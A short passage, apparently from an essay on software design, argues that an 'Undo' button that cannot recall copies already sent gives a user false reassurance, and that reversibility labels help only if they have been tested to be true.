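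A false promise of recovery is probably more dangerous than a real one. An "Undo" button that restores a document but doesn't recall the copies already sent to clients gives Dana a reason to relax without protecting her. Labels such as "you can restore this for 30 days" and "you cannot take this back" would help her decide where to focus her attention, but only if somebody has tested that they are true.
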